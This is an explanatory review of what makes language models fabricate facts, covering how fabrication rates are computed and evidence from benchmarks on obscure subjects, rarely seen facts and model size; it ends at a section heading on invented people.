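# Risk factors for fabrication by language models: obscure subjects, thin training data, low-resource languages and long reasoning chains

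## What fabrication is and how its rate is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Fabrication is invented or false content that a model states as fact, such as a nonexistent court ruling or the wrong birthday for a real person. The model presents it in the same even tone as a correct answer. Researchers mostly call this hallucination, a broader term that some also apply to faulty arithmetic and ignored instructions. Neither term implies an intention to deceive.

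Models fabricate more on some questions than on others. Commonly suspected risk factors are obscure subjects, facts that seldom occur in the training text, languages with little text to learn from, specialist fields and long chains of reasoning. A claim that any of these makes fabrication more common is a claim about its rate, which researchers compute in several ways. Their results can differ by a factor of two or more for the same answers.

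*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of fabrication. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, three popular chatbots gave three different titles, all wrong but believable for a computer scientist.

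### From training text to an answer

Developers split a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. This reduces a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.69 if *p* is 50% and 4.6 if *p* is 1%.

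A model's parametric knowledge is what its weights retain after training, which it can recall without a search engine or a document to read from. After "the capital of France is", a trained model puts nearly all its probability on one word. After "Adam Kalai's birthday is", it may spread the probability over many dates, all in the right format, rather than leave a blank for the missing fact. The software that generates the text then picks one date, and the reader can't see how widely the probability was spread.

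This first stage produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that fitting a model to text in this way produces some errors even if the text contains none. In a second stage, post-training, developers train the model further, typically on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers. Post-training strongly influences abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know, although many of the tests that developers optimise for give no credit for it. Because a model can abstain, it need not fabricate an answer when it doesn't know one. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would never fabricate, but it would also be useless.

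### Answers from memory and answers from a document

Researchers call an error intrinsic when it contradicts the user's own input and extrinsic when it contradicts the training data or the outside world. If a user pastes in a lease with a notice period of two months and the model's summary gives three, the error is intrinsic because the correct figure was in the input. The error in the birthday case is extrinsic because the model had only its weights to draw on. Kalai and colleagues give another intrinsic example, in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, an error that can't be explained by a missing fact.

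This distinction determines which experiments are relevant to which risk factor. If a model fabricates about an obscure subject because it remembers little about it, then supplying an article on the subject removes most of the problem, and a test that allows web search will mostly measure how well the search works. Closed-book tests, in which the model answers from memory alone, are the ones that can reveal an effect of obscurity or thin training data.

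*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors further. Its 9,448-item test separates four failures: the weights hold a wrong or outdated fact, the weights lack the fact, the model has the facts but reasons badly, or the model breaks an explicit instruction such as a word limit. For questions that a model could not answer from memory, it uses invented universities and awards, private records, and news from after most of the models' training had ended. Across 24 models, the rankings on wrongly stored facts and on missing facts agree only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would mean the same order), so the models whose stored facts are most reliable are not always the ones that best handle missing facts.

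Their headline "hallucination rate" is 100 minus the score, so breaking a word limit raises it just as inventing an award does. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the rate ranges from 5.6% on missing knowledge to 24.7% on reasoning, and only the knowledge part comes close to fabrication in the sense used here. Most other tests do not separate a fact the model made up from a falsehood it learned from an inaccurate web page. Both are marked wrong and counted as fabrication.

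### Three rates for the same answers

On a closed-book test, a model gets *C* questions right, gets *W* wrong and declines *D*. There are three common ways to turn these counts into a fabrication rate, and the table applies them to two imaginary models on 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right, gets 45 wrong and declines 5; model B gets 30 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 50.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Formula | Model A | Model B |
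|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | W / (C + W + D) | 45% | 20% |
| attempted questions | W / (C + W) | 47% | 40% |
| questions not answered correctly | W / (W + D) | 90% | 29% |

B knows less than A and fabricates less, but the size of the gap in fabrication depends heavily on the row. The two models look nearly alike in the second row, while in the third A's fabrication rate is three times B's.

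The second rate is the right one for a person who has an answer on the screen and wonders whether to trust it. The first describes what comes back from a whole batch of questions. The third leaves out everything the model got right and looks only at its failures: when it did not produce the correct answer, how often did it produce a false one and not an admission? A simple identity connects the first to the third:

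$$\frac{W}{C+W+D} = \left(1-\frac{C}{C+W+D}\right)\times\frac{W}{W+D}$$

The share of questions a model answers wrongly equals the share it fails to answer correctly, times the fraction of those that it answers wrongly instead of declining. For A that is 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, and for B it is 0.70 × 0.29 = 0.20. A condition such as obscurity can therefore raise the number of false answers through either factor. For example, model A might get 80 of 100 questions about famous people right, with 18 wrong and 2 declined, and 20 of 100 questions about obscure people right, with 72 wrong and 8 declined. Its wrong answers quadruple because it gets fewer questions right, while the fraction of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly stays at 90%.

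The third rate also has weaknesses. A cautious model may decline questions it could have answered, so B may know more than its 30 right answers indicate. Models also fail on different questions. The few that a very knowledgeable model fails may be the ones where it holds a confident misconception, which would make its rate look worse than its general behavior warrants.

### Long answers

A biography or a medical explanation contains many statements, so marking the whole text right or wrong loses most of the information. Researchers can instead split the text into separate claims, check each one, and divide the number of false claims by the total. FActScore, one of the earlier methods that Wu and colleagues compare with their own, works at the level of claims. Researchers who want to detect a fabrication at the word where it begins can divide the number of false tokens by the total number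 of tokens.

These rates differ even more than the question-level ones. Suppose a model writes a 400-token biography that makes 20 claims, 4 of them false, and the error in each false claim is confined to 3 tokens, such as a year or a surname. The claim-level rate is 4/20, or 20%, and the token-level rate is 12/400, or 3%. If a study counts answers with at least one falsehood, as the formal definition in Kalai and colleagues does, the rate for this biography is 100%. Claim-level rates also ignore how many claims a model makes. A cautious biography with 7 true claims and 1 false one has a lower rate, 12.5%, but contains fewer than half as many true claims.

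### How often the strongest models fabricate

For current models, the most useful figures come from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with 6,000 questions on 42 topics drawn from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1 followed in October 2026 with 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with 600 it had already published, then added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each response with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

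The test's "hallucination rate" is the third of the question-level rates, with partial answers added to the denominator. The test also has a net score from −100 to 100, which adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero for abstentions. On such a scale, model A would score 5 and model B would score 10, even though model A has the higher accuracy.

In November 2026, before OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered the ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. None of the three was near the top for accuracy, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68%. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate can be estimated from its accuracy and its net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the ends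 and zero point of the scale imply, Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong. That is roughly 69% of the questions it failed to get right, give or take about four points because the published numbers are rounded. On the same assumption, Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

Frontier models therefore show the same contrast as models A and B, and an earlier pair shows it too. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reported that, before the update, Argon answered 51% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and had a rate of 51%. The remaining rates in the table are calculated from these figures, with partial answers counted as declined, so the column for attempted questions is approximate.

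| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 51% | 7% | 13% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 19% | 23% | 51% |

Argon's rate was 15% on the old version and 4% on the new one, but Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across the two, so the drop is not a measured improvement. Removing easy questions cannot explain the drop, because the rate's denominator excludes questions that the model gets right. The new and repaired questions are a likelier explanation, unless the model or the grading also changed.

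Chance has little effect on these figures, because with 3,000 questions the standard error on an accuracy of 68% is under one point. There is also little sign that developers have trained on the published questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on public and private questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and a mean difference of 0.2 points. The larger concern is that the company selects hard questions, so Fable 5.1's 22% error rate does not apply to everyday questions. The 69% figure is not the share of its answers that are false.

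A low hallucination rate alone also doesn't show that a model is good. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which, judging by its name, has about a billion weights and is tiny by current standards. The press has also confused the measures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presented Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon ranks first on the net score, and Argon has a lower hallucination rate.

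Models have still improved over a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, frontier models had net scores only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Carbon has since scored 54, on a version of the test where most models score lower than they did on the first. Between those two results, when GPT-5.5 led for accuracy with 57%, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. The newest models have raised the record for knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows that a high rank for accuracy does not indicate what a model does when it fails to answer correctly.

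Developers publish their own evidence in model cards or system cards, which describe the testing of a newly released model, but these are a weaker basis for comparison. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reviewed Google's cards for that model and concluded that hallucinations are down. He also complained that the safety card often gave scores without explaining how to interpret them, and that it changed which older model it compared Argon with so that Argon always scored better.

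### When a risk factor is a cause

The term "risk factor" comes from epidemiology, where it means a condition associated with a higher rate of some bad outcome. For language models, it means a condition under which the fabrication rate, calculated over a stated denominator, is higher. This association doesn't establish that the condition causes fabrication. Fabrication might be more common on obscure subjects because they are obscure, or because people who write test questions about them tend to ask for harder details.

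One way to tell these apart is to vary one condition and keep the others fixed. For example, a researcher can ask the same model, in identical wording, for the birth years of famous and forgotten politicians, or ask the same question in English and Swahili. The comparison is less reliable if the questions also differ in other ways.

A dose-response curve is stronger evidence than a single difference between two groups. If rarity in the training data causes fabrication, the fabrication rate should fall at each step from facts that occur once to those that occur ten, a hundred and a thousand times. Even a smooth curve does not prove that rarity is the cause, because another factor can vary with it. For example, facts that appear a thousand times may also be simpler.

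The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that change the training data. Researchers can train two copies of a model on text that differs only in whether it contains certain facts, or delete the documents that mention a fact and train again. If they choose the facts at random, a fact's difficulty can be correlated with the model's exposure to it only by chance. These experiments are expensive, so they tend to use small models, and whether the results carry over to large ones is an open question. The effect can also change direction. Kalai and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gekhman and others in which further training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

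In studies without such control, the first confounder to check is question difficulty, including the easily overlooked chance of guessing correctly. A model that knows nothing and guesses will be wrong 364 times out of 365 on birthdays but only half the time on yes-or-no questions. Its fabrication rate is nearly double on birthdays, even though its ignorance and willingness to guess are the same in both tests. Answer length also matters, since a longer answer has more places to go wrong.

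The judge's mistakes also affect the measured rate. Suppose a model answers 59 of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 36. If the judge marks 2% of the right answers as wrong, the rate over questions not answered correctly rises from 12% to about 15%. The same error rate barely changes the 90% for model A, which has 45 wrong answers, so such mistakes penalise careful models most. A reference answer, such as the one Artificial Analysis gives its judge, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the judge must still recognise a variant spelling of a name or a second defensible date. If the judge does this less well for little-known people than for famous ones, the measured rate will rise with obscurity even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

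## Obscure subjects

An obscure subject is one that gets little public attention. A language model that knows little about such a subject can invent facts, but it can also say little, so less knowledge does not necessarily mean more fabrication. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) shows both reactions in an example about the Donald L. Conner House, a listed historic building in the United States. Gemini 3.1 Pro named its architect, address and year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 listed five facts but none of those three. GPT-5.4 credited the house to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference text contradicted both claims.

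### Measures of popularity

Researchers estimate a subject's popularity, or how much attention it gets, from online activity. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia article as a stand-in for how often the web mentions the subject. Counting names across billions of tokens takes a lot of computation and is error-prone, and OpenAI had not released the training text of GPT-3, one of the models they tested.

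Another measure is the number of statements about the subject in Wikidata, a free database that stores each fact as a subject, a property and a value (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). This count reflects how much volunteers and automated programs have recorded, and it doesn't always rise with page views. A human gene may have a long entry copied from scientific catalogues but hardly any readers, while an actor in a new television series may have many readers but a short entry.

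A crude measure of a subject's obscurity is whether Wikipedia has an article on it. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) collected 7,919 subjects from real conversations between users and chatbots. Half of them had no article, so people do bring up subjects that are obscure by this measure.

Whether a subject counts as obscure also depends on the cut-off. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sorts subjects into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. When popularity is measured by votes on the film site IMDb, the head contains 767 titles and the torso 4,113, which leaves 99.94% of titles in the tail. A film ranked 5,000th would therefore count as a tail subject, though plenty of people have seen it. For DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, the paper uses the number of recorded facts instead, and the tail contains 83% of subjects.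 *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition of the long tail, the subjects and facts that each come up rarely.

The difficulty of a question depends on more than how obscure its subject is. Naming the record label of a famous album is hard, while the nationality of an unknown footballer can be easy to guess from the player's name. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) estimate the two factors separately. They combine seven statistics into a popularity score, including page views, Wikidata statements and the length of the Wikipedia article, and they rate how hard each requested detail usually is. On questions they had held back, the combined estimate had a rank correlation of only −0.40 with the models' scores, so much of what makes a question hard is captured by neither measure. They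 also fitted the weights of the seven statistics to models' results, which helps to adjust scores for difficulty but would make it circular to use the popularity score to prove that popularity helps.

### The early tests

Mallen and colleagues built a test called PopQA, with about 14,000 questions based on 16 types of Wikidata fact, such as a person's occupation or a book's author. They tested ten models from the GPT-3, GPT-Neo and OPT families. GPT-3 got 35% of all questions right, but its davinci-003 version got only 19% right on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. Model size hardly helped on those questions. GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion weights and 16% with 20 billion. Larger models mostly improved on popular subjects, so popularity predicted their results better than those of smaller models. The correlation between a subject's popularity (on a logarithmic scale)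 and a correct answer was about 0.4 for davinci-003 and 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights.

The effect of popularity depended on the type of fact. Accuracy rose steadily with popularity for questions about a film's director. For questions about a subject's country, it was high at every level of popularity and showed no trend. Mallen and colleagues suspect that models often guess the country from surface clues, such as the form of a name. When they gave a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights a relevant paragraph from Wikipedia, it beat the unaided davinci-003 on the 4,000 least popular questions. The smaller model evidently understood the questions but lacked the facts to answer them on its own.

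PopQA measures only accuracy, so it counts a wrong name, an empty reply and "I don't know" all as failures. If davinci-003 answered all of those 4,000 questions, it fabricated 81% of the time, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether it answered them all.

Head-to-Tail is more useful here because it records abstentions. Sun and colleagues wrote 18,171 questions from templates and used each template equally often for head, torso and tail subjects, so the mix of question types is the same at each level of popularity. They told 16 models to answer briefly, or to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. ChatGPT graded the answers, and its verdicts matched a human check on 98% of a sample of 840. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

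| Model | Subjects | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | head | 40% | 23% | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | torso | 33% | 20% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | tail | 19% | 16% | 46% | 20% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | head | 16% | 30% | 65% | 36% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | torso | 13% | 33% | 71% | 38% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | tail | 6% | 39% | 86% | 41% |

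Both models answered a smaller share of questions correctly for obscure ("tail") subjects than for well-known ("head") ones. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, declined about as often for the tail (55%) as for the head (54%), so it gave more false answers about the tail. GPT-4 declined 36% of head questions and 65% of tail questions, and its false answers fell by about a third. Two of its three fabrication rates fell with obscurity, but the third rose because the answers it did give were more likely to be false.

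GPT-4's results on films are more extreme. It correctly answered 59% of questions about popular films (the head) and 11% of questions about obscure ones (the tail), but gave false answers to 15% of the questions in each group. Because it attempted fewer tail questions, 57% of its answers to them were wrong, compared with 20% for the head.

Even on the most popular tenth of head subjects, GPT-4 got only 46% of questions right, which suggests that the templates asked for difficult details. Sun and colleagues also sorted the DBpedia questions by how common the requested attribute was. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 43% to 37% on the rarer attributes, while ChatGPT's rose from 19% to 22%, so an attribute's rarity affected accuracy less consistently than the subject's obscurity did.

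### Long answers about little-known subjects

Short questions test whether a model can retrieve one chosen fact, but a model asked for a biography chooses which facts to state, which makes fabrication harder to compare across subjects. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had three systems write biographies of 183 people, a task chosen partly because the subjects range from famous to obscure. Human annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. The average share of supported claims was 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5% for the three systems.

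This score measures precision, the share of a model's claims that a source supports, so it equals one minus the claim-level rate. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, points out that the score does not measure recall, the share of known facts that the model mentions. Short, cautious biographies therefore have an advantage. The sample also leaves out the most obscure people, because everyone in it had a Wikipedia article.

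Zhao and colleagues had 15 models write about each of 7,919 subjects that users had asked about, and automatically checked the resulting 118,785 texts against material from web searches. The models consistently fabricated more about subjects without a Wikipedia article. This is the most direct early evidence on fabrication rather than accuracy.

Two features of the comparison could exaggerate the gap. Subjects without an article probably have less written about them elsewhere on the web, so a true claim about them is more likely to lack support and be counted as fabricated. The groups may also differ in their mix of subjects, such as the share that are products or cities, and Zhao and colleagues found fabrication rates vary by field. PopQA and Head-to-Tail avoid the second problem by comparing questions of the same type.

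### When precision falls with popularity

Giordano and Razniewski measure both precision and recall. They give a model a subject's name and ask for every fact it can give about the subject, as short statements in Wikidata's format. Another model checks a sample of the statements against the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. In June 2026 they used this method to compare 600 subjects, 200 at each of three levels of popularity, defined by the number of Wikidata statements.

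| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |

DeepSeek V3.2 fits the standard view, since its claims about obscure subjects are supported less often than its claims about popular ones. GPT-5.4's claims about obscure subjects are supported more often, although, like DeepSeek, it recalls more about popular subjects. Llama 4 Scout lists so little about any subject that popularity makes little difference.

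A model can produce GPT-5.4's pattern by making fewer claims when it knows less. Suppose it makes 60 claims about a film star, starting with the birthplace and famous roles, then moving on to minor awards and early television work, which it remembers less reliably. Of these, 37 are supported (62%). About the mayor of a small town, it makes only the 10 claims it is surest of, and 7 are supported (70%). The model knows far less about the mayor, but its precision is higher and it makes only 3 unsupported claims, compared with 23 about the film star.

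The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and tells the model to return an empty list for a subject it doesn't know. In a separate experiment, Giordano and Razniewski varied the suggested numbers for the same subjects, and both models were more precise with the shortest lists. GPT-5.4's precision fell from 66% with the shortest lists to between 52% and 55% with longer ones, and DeepSeek's fell from 56% to between 31% and 36%. A likely reason for the two models' opposite trends is therefore that GPT-5.4 shortens its lists more than DeepSeek does when a subject is obscure. Comparing the length of their lists at each level of popularity would test this.

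The size of GPT-5.4's decline is uncertain. Each precision figure is based on 500 statements, so the seven-point drop is a little over twice its standard error, and statements about the same subject are not independent. DeepSeek's eleven-point rise is more certain.

An unsupported statement may also be true. In the main experiment with 20 models, the documents contradicted 7% of the statements and neither confirmed nor contradicted another 44%. For example, the judge could not confirm that Derozio Memorial College is in Rajarhat, because the passages provided mentioned only Kolkata, which includes Rajarhat. Twenty documents probably cover a smaller share of what is known about a celebrity than about a village, so true details about celebrities may go unconfirmed more often. That could explain some of GPT-5.4's decline, though DeepSeek's precision rose under the same rules.

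Nor are the test's least popular subjects very obscure. Giordano and Razniewski required at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of 2,000 characters, so the results leave open what GPT-5.4 does with a name that has almost no trace online. (Subjects that don't exist at all raise a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

### Errors that come from knowing something

Errors about popular subjects can also have a different origin. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two small open models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Obama was born in Honolulu, so "Chicago" is wrong, but it draws on a real association because texts often mention Obama and Chicago together. The association misleads people too. The paper's example of a correct completion has Obama studying in Chicago, but he taught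 law there and took his degrees elsewhere.

A model might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". It has no information about this Brenda Johnston, so it generates a plausible city that has no connection with her.

To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information inside the model from the subject's name to the place where the model predicts the next word, and measured how much its probabilities changed. A large change means that the answer depended on the name. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. They then grouped 12,293 questions for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, by the monthly page views of their subjects.

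| Subjects | Right | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

An error counts as associated if it depends on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does. As subjects become more popular, wrong answers fall from 95% to 48%, but associated errors become fourteen times as common. They make up about 1% of the errors about the least popular subjects and 29% of those about the most popular, so most errors are unassociated even for famous subjects. The cut-off is strict, though, and more errors would count as associated under a lower one.

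A warning system based on popularity, such as one that sends questions about people with few page views to a search engine, would miss the Chicago error. A question about Brenda Johnston would trigger it, but one about Obama never would. The more famous a subject is, the more associations a model has learned that fit the wrong question. Correct answers are still more likely for popular subjects, but popularity can't separate correct answers about a famous person from false ones, because the person is equally popular in both cases.

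The model's internal signals do little better. Cheang and colleagues tested existing methods for detecting errors from a model's internal activity or its confidence. The methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at telling Llama's unassociated errors from its correct answers, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. After being trained to refuse, the model declined 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

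Associations can also cause errors when an obscure subject shares its name with a better-known one. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it answered Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a much better-known novel with the same title. The correct answer was Stuart Woods. To check the subject's popularity, a system would have to identify which *Choke* the user meant.

A model that recognises a subject can still get details about it wrong. Robertson and colleagues asked 25 models to write short overviews of random Wikidata subjects, including three specified details in each. Among models with 8 to 32 billion weights, an average of 55% of the attempted overviews did not match the subject's description, compared with 12% for larger commercial models. But about 40% of the stronger models' responses got exactly one of the three details wrong. This figure somewhat overstates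 fabrication, since Robertson and colleagues also count a missing detail as wrong.

### When reasoning matters more than recall

*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) tested whether models do worse on obscure subjects when a question calls for an explanation. One of its 15,000 questions asks why a certain politician wouldn't need a visa to attend a football final. Half the questions are about subjects with many facts in Wikidata, and half are about subjects with few. Both halves use the same common-sense rules, so the reasoning stays the same while the names change. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched an accepted explanation.

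| Model | Right, popular subjects | Right, obscure subjects | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 39.2% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% | 0.7 |

With 7,500 questions in each half, gaps of less than a point could be due to chance. Obscurity made no measurable difference to the accuracy of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek V3.2 has the same small gap but a much lower score, so a small gap doesn't require high accuracy.

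The form of the questions probably explains much of this. One asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. There are three accepted explanations: An is not a South Korean citizen; An was born in 2003, long after Choi took office in 1979; and Choi did not become president through a public election. Any one of them is enough, so a model that knows how Choi came to power can answer without having heard of An. By contrast, a PopQA question about an obscure author's occupation requires knowledge of that author.

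Toroghi and colleagues also applied FActScore to the responses that GPT-4o had marked correct. Even these often included unsupported claims, especially for obscure subjects. For example, a model can give a valid reason why someone needs no visa but add an invented detail about their career, which raises the claim-level fabrication rate without changing accuracy. As in WildHallucinations, some of the difference may arise because the sources used for checking, here Wikidata and Wikipedia, have less information about obscure people.

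### The strength of the link

A subject's popularity is strongly linked to accuracy when a model must recall a fact from memory. GPT-4's accuracy halved from the most to the least popular subjects, and Llama 3 8B's fell from about half to one in twenty. The link is weak when general knowledge or the wording of the question supplies most of the answer, as in CommonWhy and the PopQA questions about countries.

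Whether models give more false short answers about obscure subjects depends on the model and on whether the rate is measured over all questions or only attempted answers. From the most to the least popular subjects, false answers as a share of all questions fell by about a third for GPT-4, rose by about a quarter for Llama 2 and doubled for Llama 3 8B, which was not invited to decline. As a share of attempted answers, they rose for all three, so short answers about obscure subjects deserve more suspicion than those about famous ones. The evidence for longer texts is mixed. The 15 models in WildHallucinations fabricated more about subjects without a Wikipedia article, but of the three newer models that Giordano and Razniewski compared, only DeepSeek V3.2 was clearly less precise on less popular subjects.

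## Facts that occur rarely in the training data

A subject's popularity is only a rough guide to how often a particular fact about it occurs in the training text, a number called the fact's exposure count. Millions of documents may name a head of state while only two mention the street where she grew up. Few people have heard of the Teton Dam in Idaho, but those who write about it usually do so because it collapsed in June 1976, so that date may occur many times in the training text. If exposure count matters more than popularity, a model should be more reliable on the date of the dam's collapse than on the head of state's street.

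### Counting relevant documents

The same fact can appear in many wordings, so a simple text search won't find every exposure. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues instead counted documents that name both a question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counts if it mentions both Dante and Florence. Their software took about three weeks to link the names in 2.1 terabytes of text to database entries. In a hand check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. True exposure counts are therefore probably about a third of the published ones, but that barely changes the shape of the curve if the fraction is similar for common and rare facts.

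BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions when its training data contained about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000. Models from the GPT-Neo family showed the same trend.

Across all questions, models are more accurate when more documents name the subject, whether or not those documents also contain the answer. But among questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents, the subject's popularity doesn't predict accuracy.

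Questions about rare facts are evidently not harder to understand than other questions, though their answers could still be harder to memorise. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when given the right paragraph.

To test for a causal link, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They then picked 100 trivia questions at each level of exposure, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did about equally badly on questions that had few.

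The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training. Any general decline from this would show most on questions that the first model could answer. Kandpal and colleagues describe that decline as slight, so it is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The experiment is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers. It doesn't measure how much a model improves when it sees a fact ten times instead of once, because the researchers deleted either all the relevant documents for a question or none of them.

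These results measure accuracy, but they probably reflect fabrication too, because each prompt contained four solved questions and a fifth for the model to answer, with no invitation to decline. If BLOOM always gave an answer, it was wrong on up to 75% of questions with about 10 relevant documents. The true figure is somewhat lower because exact-match grading rejected some correct answers with unusual wording.

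### Model size and the literature on a topic

Larger models recall more rare facts, but BLOOM improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended its trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that it would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people who had the text in front of them. Their introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵ for competitive accuracy. The estimate assumes that only size changes, so it doesn't apply to models with better training data or methods.

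Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, examined size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automatic checker then compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with online catalogues. A perfect match scored 1, and contradicted details lowered the score, to a minimum of 0. For 16 models of known size, they fitted this formula:

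$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

*P* is the number of weights, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. In a straight-line fit, ten times as many works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08, while ten times as many weights raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family.

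Smith and colleagues offer an explanation based on superposition, in which a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to hold them. The facts overlap, so recalling one is subject to interference from others. A fact that appears often in the training data leaves a stronger signal, and a larger model has less interference. The researchers say their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

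*S* also doesn't measure how often a model encountered each work in training. A model asked for ten works on a topic with a million publications can list the most famous ones, each of which it may have read about thousands of times. If the topic has only 40 publications, the model has to recall a quarter of them. Part of the fall in quality may therefore come from having fewer well-known works to choose from.

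The study shows what models did when they knew too little. The prompt required ten references and no commentary. Of the 912 combinations of model and topic, only one produced a refusal, from GPT-5 Nano on biometric voter registration, and one other produced nothing. In nearly all the rest, the models filled or almost filled the list, and the smallest models often did so with made-up references that followed a standard pattern. A prompt that allowed shorter lists might have led to fewer made-up references.

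### Experiments with invented people

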